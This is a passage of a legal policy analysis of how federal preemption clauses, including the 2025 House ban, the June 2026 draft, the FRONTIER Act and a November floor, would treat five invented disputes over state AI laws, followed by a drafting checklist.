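A federal floor normally preserves state laws that are "more protective", so somebody has to decide which laws qualify. This is easy when a state shortens a deadline from 72 hours to 24. It is harder when a state requires developers to publish test results that the federal rules keep confidential. Publishing them lets outside researchers check the company's work, but it might also help an attacker, which is why the federal rules protect them. A law requiring a chatbot to tell parents about a child's distress could likewise protect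 some children and endanger others who are afraid of their parents.

Congress could leave these decisions to the courts or give them to a federal agency. Courts would be slow and might rule differently in different places. The federal statute on electronic fund transfers uses an agency, letting the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau determine whether a state law protects consumers more than federal law does. If the bureau finds a state law inconsistent, a bank that relies on the finding in good faith is not liable under that law, even if the bureau later reverses the finding. Agency decisions like these give companies an answer they can act on, but an administration hostile to state AI laws could use the same power to block many of them.

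The Clean Air Act's method favours states more, because the state makes the judgment first and the federal agency can reject it only on limited grounds. For AI, a reasonable compromise would be to presume that a state law is more protective unless a developer can show in court that obeying it would increase a specific danger. The statute should specify whether to compare single duties or whole laws. Comparing whole laws would let a state weaken one safeguard and make up for it with another.

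A floor also doesn't resolve conflicts between state laws. The two states in the earlier example, with opposite rules on medical questions, could both claim to protect patients more than federal law does. No such conflict over models exists yet, so this is a poor reason to reject a floor. But Congress could add a narrow ceiling that applies only when two states' duties would force a developer to train separate models.

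Companies object that they would have to follow the federal rules as well as every state's. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a trade association's campaign for a single set of rules while Congress considers a floor. Congress could reduce duplication by requiring states to accept a federal report in place of their own when it contains the same information. SB 53 already allows California to accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal law.

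The political difficulty is harder to solve because companies have supported federal duties partly for the preemption that came with them, and a floor removes that incentive. A bill would probably still need some Republican votes in the Senate. Maloy's sponsorship suggests that some Republicans would support a floor, particularly those from states that want to write their own rules.

### The options compared

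| Option | What states would lose | What would replace it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| House ban, 2025 | Nearly all laws aimed at AI, for ten years | Nothing | Leaves most harms specific to AI without rules |
| Executive order and proposed trade commission statement | Nothing directly, though they face lawsuits and threats to funding | Nothing | Neither has the force of a statute, and a new administration can withdraw both |
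| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development, and use rules that impose an "undue burden" | Whatever Congress enacts | Nobody can tell in advance which use rules survive |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, with the extent unclear | A duty of care and a federal power to block models | The override may reach further than the federal duties |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years | Federal safety plans, audits and incident reports for large frontier developers | Displaces model rules unrelated to catastrophic risk |
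| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Federal duties on the same subjects, which state attorneys general can enforce | "New" is ambiguous, and preemption can begin before the federal rules do |
| Ceiling with waivers | Stricter model rules, unless a federal agency approves them | A national standard and perhaps one state alternative | Approval can change with each administration |
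| Federal floor, November 2026 | Very little, mainly rules that conflict with federal duties | A national minimum | Somebody must decide what is "more protective", and states can still contradict each other |

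## Five disputes tested against four draft clauses

Applying a clause's wording to particular facts is a good way to find its faults before Congress votes on it. The five disputes here are invented, but each resembles a real law, bill or lawsuit. Four of them involve a state statute, which the state enforces with civil fines.

For each dispute, start with the words that displace state law and ask whether they cover this particular duty. If they do, look for a savings clause that preserves it. Then work out what the losing side would argue, including any argument from implied preemption. The four clauses are:

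- The House ban of 2025, which covered state laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, as the Future of Privacy Forum summarises it. Laws that apply to AI and everything else alike would have survived.
- Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft. It bars any state "law or regulation" that specifically regulates the development of an AI model.
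- Section 9 of Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, which bars any "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that puts new substantive obligations on AI developers about risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports.
- The November floor, which so far exists only in summaries. The results below therefore assume a clause that preserves any state law "more protective" than the federal one.

### A 24-hour deadline for incident reports

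Somebody steals the weights of a frontier model two months after its release. Nobody is in immediate danger. State law gives the developer 24 hours to tell the state's emergency office. The June draft would allow 15 days for a federal report, and the FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours. (Both would shorten this to 24 hours if the incident put lives at imminent risk.)

The House ban would block the state's reporting deadline, because a reporting duty aimed at AI models regulates them. No federal reporting requirement would replace it. The state could still use its general data-breach law, but such laws usually protect personal information, so they would be little help if the thief took only model weights.

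Section 9 would probably block the deadline too. Its list of subjects includes developers' reports to states about security incidents and specifically mentions stolen weights. The state would argue that a deadline isn't a "substantive" obligation, since federal law already requires a report and the state only wants one sooner. A court would probably reject this argument, because the state also requires a separate report to a separate office and can fine a developer that doesn't send it.

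Under the June draft, a court could decide either way, for reasons given after the table. Under the floor, the state would very likely win. The developer could object that hurried reports contain more mistakes and take engineers away from stopping the thief, but it would struggle to show that a later warning protects people better.

### A hiring law that depends on the developer's tests

A state bars employers from using AI to screen job applicants unless they have the results of bias tests on the underlying model. A warehouse company uses a screening tool built on a large developer's model. The developer has run those tests but won't share the results.

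The House ban would block this law, since a screening tool is an automated decision system. The exception for general laws wouldn't apply because this statute singles out AI, though the state could argue that it is only enforcing its policy against discrimination, which applies to every employer.

The June draft would probably leave the law in force, because it preserves state laws on the "use" of AI products and the duty falls on the employer. The developer's best reply relies on the draft's definition of "development", which *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* quotes. Because that definition includes evaluating a model before deployment, the developer could argue that the state is regulating the developer's evaluations through its customers. That argument would be much stronger if the state also ordered developers to hand over their evaluation results.

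Section 9 wouldn't affect the law, because the only disclosures and audits it covers are about catastrophic risks, and biased hiring isn't one. The state should still ask for bias results specifically. If it ordered developers to hand over "all test results", the order would include tests of whether a model can help with weapons, and section 9 would block that part.

The floor would probably preserve the law as well. The developer might argue that its results are trade secrets, which the FRONTIER Act lets developers remove from the reports they publish. But a confidential disclosure to an employer isn't publication, and the federal reports cover other dangers.

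Even where the hiring law survives, it may not achieve much. The warehouse company can't force the developer to share anything, so it would have to find another supplier or stop using the tool. If enough employers did so, the developer might give in, but that is less likely in a small state than in California.

### A lawsuit over a child's death

A child dies by suicide after months of conversations with the homework chatbot. The parents sue the company under the state's ordinary negligence and product liability law, claiming that it designed the chatbot carelessly and gave no adequate warning.

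The House ban would probably have let them sue. LawAI describes it as preempting state AI laws that aren't generally applicable, and negligence law applies to everybody. The company would argue that a verdict about a chatbot's design regulates an AI system just as a statute does. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in the balloon catheter case, but the device statute had no exception for general laws. A statute written for AI lawsuits, such as California's bar on blaming an AI's autonomy, would have been more likely to be preempted.

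The June draft gives the parents the clearest protection of the four. It provides that nothing in section 121 "abridges or alters any remedy existing under the common law" of a state. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office said these remedies include product liability claims. The company could still argue that the suit conflicts with another part of the act, because the clause limits only section 121.

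Section 9 contains no such sentence. The parents would probably still win the preemption argument, because one child's suicide isn't a catastrophic risk under the FRONTIER Act. They should also be able to sue under a floor, unless their lawsuit contradicted a federal agency's decision about this danger.

### A ban on AI therapy

The easiest of the five disputes is over a state law that forbids companies from offering AI as therapy. The House ban would block the law because the law restricts AI systems, but the other three clauses would leave it in force.

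The state might have avoided the House ban by passing a law that didn't mention AI and forbade any unlicensed person or company to offer therapy. A court could have accepted it as a general law. The ban would then have encouraged states to write vaguer statutes, which are harder for companies to follow.

The June draft preserves laws on "offering" an AI service, and DLA Piper expected it to leave state rules on companion bots alone. A developer could object that people also describe their panic attacks to general-purpose chatbots, and that only retraining would stop a model from answering as a therapist might. This objection would be serious if a state treated every such conversation as therapy, but the state can avoid it by defining "offering" by how a company presents its product.

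Section 9 doesn't list therapy or anything like it. Under the floor, a company might argue that a ban on AI therapy isn't "more protective" because it takes help away from people who can't find a human therapist. A court should never have to consider that argument, since the federal minimum is about frontier safety. But if the clause preserved *only* laws that are more protective, somebody would make it. Congress should add a sentence that preserves state laws on subjects the act doesn't address.

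### A safety test before children can use a chatbot

A state bars companies from selling a chatbot to minors unless its underlying model has been through a specified test of how it responds to talk of self-harm. The homework company licenses its model from a developer that hasn't run the test.

The House ban would block the law. The state would say it is controlling sales to children, as it does with many other products, but the law applies only to AI.

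Section 9 would preserve the state law because the section exempts laws protecting minors without conditions. The developer might fairly describe the law as a testing rule for models, but self-harm tests are not among the listed subjects.

The floor would probably preserve the law too. The contrary argument is that a developer might train its model to pass by refusing to talk to a distressed child at all, which could leave the child worse off. Under the June draft, a court could again decide either way.

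### The results

"Survives" means that the state can enforce its law or that the parents can sue.

| Dispute | House ban, 2025 | June draft, section 121 | FRONTIER Act, section 9 | November floor (assumed wording) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports within 24 hours | Blocked | **Either way** | Probably blocked | Survives |
| Employers must obtain bias results | Blocked | Probably survives | Survives | Probably survives |
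| Parents sue over a child's death | Probably survives | Survives | Probably survives | Survives |
| Ban on AI therapy | Blocked | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Safety test before sale to minors | Blocked | **Either way** | Survives | Probably survives |

The House ban gives the most predictable answers because it removes nearly every state rule. Answers under the June draft are uncertain because they depend on separating a model's development from what happens afterwards.

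#### Incident reports: when does development end?

The June draft's sponsors presented it as a replacement for the state frontier laws, all of which require incident reports. But the draft preserves state laws on activities after deployment, and the thief in this dispute stole the model's weights two months after release. On a plain reading, the state could enforce its 24-hour reporting deadline, even though the sponsors apparently wanted one federal system.

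The developer would rely on the draft's findings, which call for "uniform Federal oversight" of model development. It would add that a separate state deadline disrupts the federal reporting system. These arguments might persuade a judge who gives weight to purpose, but a judge who follows the text closely would probably side with the state.

If the thief had taken an unreleased model, the developer would have a better case, but the draft's two definitions of "deploy" complicate it. The general definition requires a developer to make a model available to a third party, while Section 121 requires only that the developer make it "available for use". A developer whose own engineers already use the model might therefore have deployed it for purposes of preemption but not of its federal duties.

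Section 9 avoids this difficulty by listing incident reports as a subject. But if the state passed its law before Congress acted, the ambiguity of "new" matters. Under the June draft, states could not "continue in effect" a law on model development, which plainly included existing laws. The state would point out that section 9 drops those words. The developer would point to the phrase "adopt or enforce", which suggests that the sponsors also had existing laws in mind.

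The outcome also depends on dates. Suppose the theft happens 30 days after the FRONTIER Act becomes law. The developer has to send its 72-hour report through a system that the Commerce Department has 180 days to build. If the system isn't ready, the developer has no official channel for the federal report, and section 9 may already have displaced the state reporting requirement. The developer would clearly have to report only an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that report would go to a law enforcement agency. During those months, any state that relied on its own reporting law would be worse off than if Congress had done nothing.

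#### The safety test: is a sales ban really a rule about models?

The developer's best precedent is the slaughterhouse case mentioned near the start. California had banned both the slaughter of animals that could not walk and the sale of their meat, and it argued that federal law governed slaughterhouses but not sales. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in 2012. If it worked, a state could impose any rule it liked on slaughterhouses by rewriting the rule as a ban on selling the meat.

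A ban on selling chatbots with untested models looks similar, because the sale's legality depends on whether someone has tested the model. The state would cite *Bates*, the peanut farmers' case, in which the Court refused to treat a rule about sales as a labelling rule just because a manufacturer might respond by changing its label. It would also cite the June draft's protection for laws on the "distribution" and "offering" of AI products. The meat statute had no comparable sentence about sales.

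The answer may depend on when the test must happen. The draft defines development to include deciding, before deployment, whether a model meets "applicable safety or capability thresholds". If the state requires the developer to run the test before release, it is regulating that decision. The state has a much better case if the homework company can run the test itself on a model already on the market. A state legislator who wanted the law to survive would therefore write it as a test of the finished product that any seller could carry out.

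Section 9 is clear here, but it may be broader than its sponsors intended. Developers sell the same models for products used by adults and children. If California required a self-harm test for every chatbot that minors can use, most large developers would probably run it on all their main models, and one state would have set a national testing rule. A state could also add questions about biological weapons to its child-safety test. Developers would object that those questions have little to do with protecting minors, and a court would have to decide how close the connection must be. Congress may be happy to let states go this far to protect children, but it should decide that deliberately.

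#### The parents' lawsuit: what changed between June and July

Two wording changes between the June draft and the FRONTIER Act left lawsuits less protected from federal preemption. The sponsors removed the sentence on common-law remedies. They also replaced "law or regulation", which is close to the boat safety statute's wording, with a phrase ending in "other requirement", which courts are more likely to interpret as covering lawsuits.

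Neither change hurts these parents, because their claim isn't about a catastrophe. The changes could hurt the families in the earlier example of an attack that killed 60 people, if they claimed that the developer should have warned the public. They would have to rely on the exemption for general laws that "do not target" AI developers, and the developer would reply that a verdict about its warnings targets it.

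Restoring the June sentence would help but wouldn't be enough. In nearly every state, a wrongful death claim depends on a statute rather than the common law, and several states have put their product liability rules into statutes too. The June draft's separate protection for general laws would probably cover these claims, but a clause that mentioned them would be safer.

### A checklist for the clause

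1. **Define everyone the clause mentions.** The FRONTIER Act defines "frontier developer" for its federal duties and "artificial intelligence developer" for preemption, but section 9 also uses "developer" alone. Neither section 9 nor the act's list of definitions explains "deployer", although companies that are "solely" deployers fall outside the ban. The clause should also displace state duties only for companies that have the matching federal ones.

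2. **Say what happens to lawsuits.** One possible sentence is: "Nothing in this Act, or in any rule, approval or assessment under it, displaces a claim for damages under a state's common law or its statutes on negligence, product liability or wrongful death." If Congress wants a federal approval to block some claims, it should list them and limit the protection to dangers that the agency examined.

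3. **Give a rule for mixed duties.** If the hiring law also ordered developers to hand over their results, a court might have to decide whether one displaced sentence brings down the whole statute. The clause should say that it displaces a state law "only to the extent" that it imposes a listed duty on a developer. It should also say whether a duty on a seller survives when the seller can comply only by getting a retrained or newly tested model. Either answer is better than silence, because states and companies could plan around it.

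4. **Name whoever compares state and national protection.** Suppose the Commerce Department adopts its own self-harm test and the state keeps a different one. A model trained to do well on the first might do worse on the second. A floor that preserves "more protective" laws needs to say who decides between them, how long the decision may take, who has to prove what, and whether the state law applies in the meantime.

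5. **Run each dispute on several dates.** Try the day after enactment, the day before the federal rules take effect and the day after a court strikes them down. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act has no severability clause, which would say whether the rest of the act stands if a court removes part of it.
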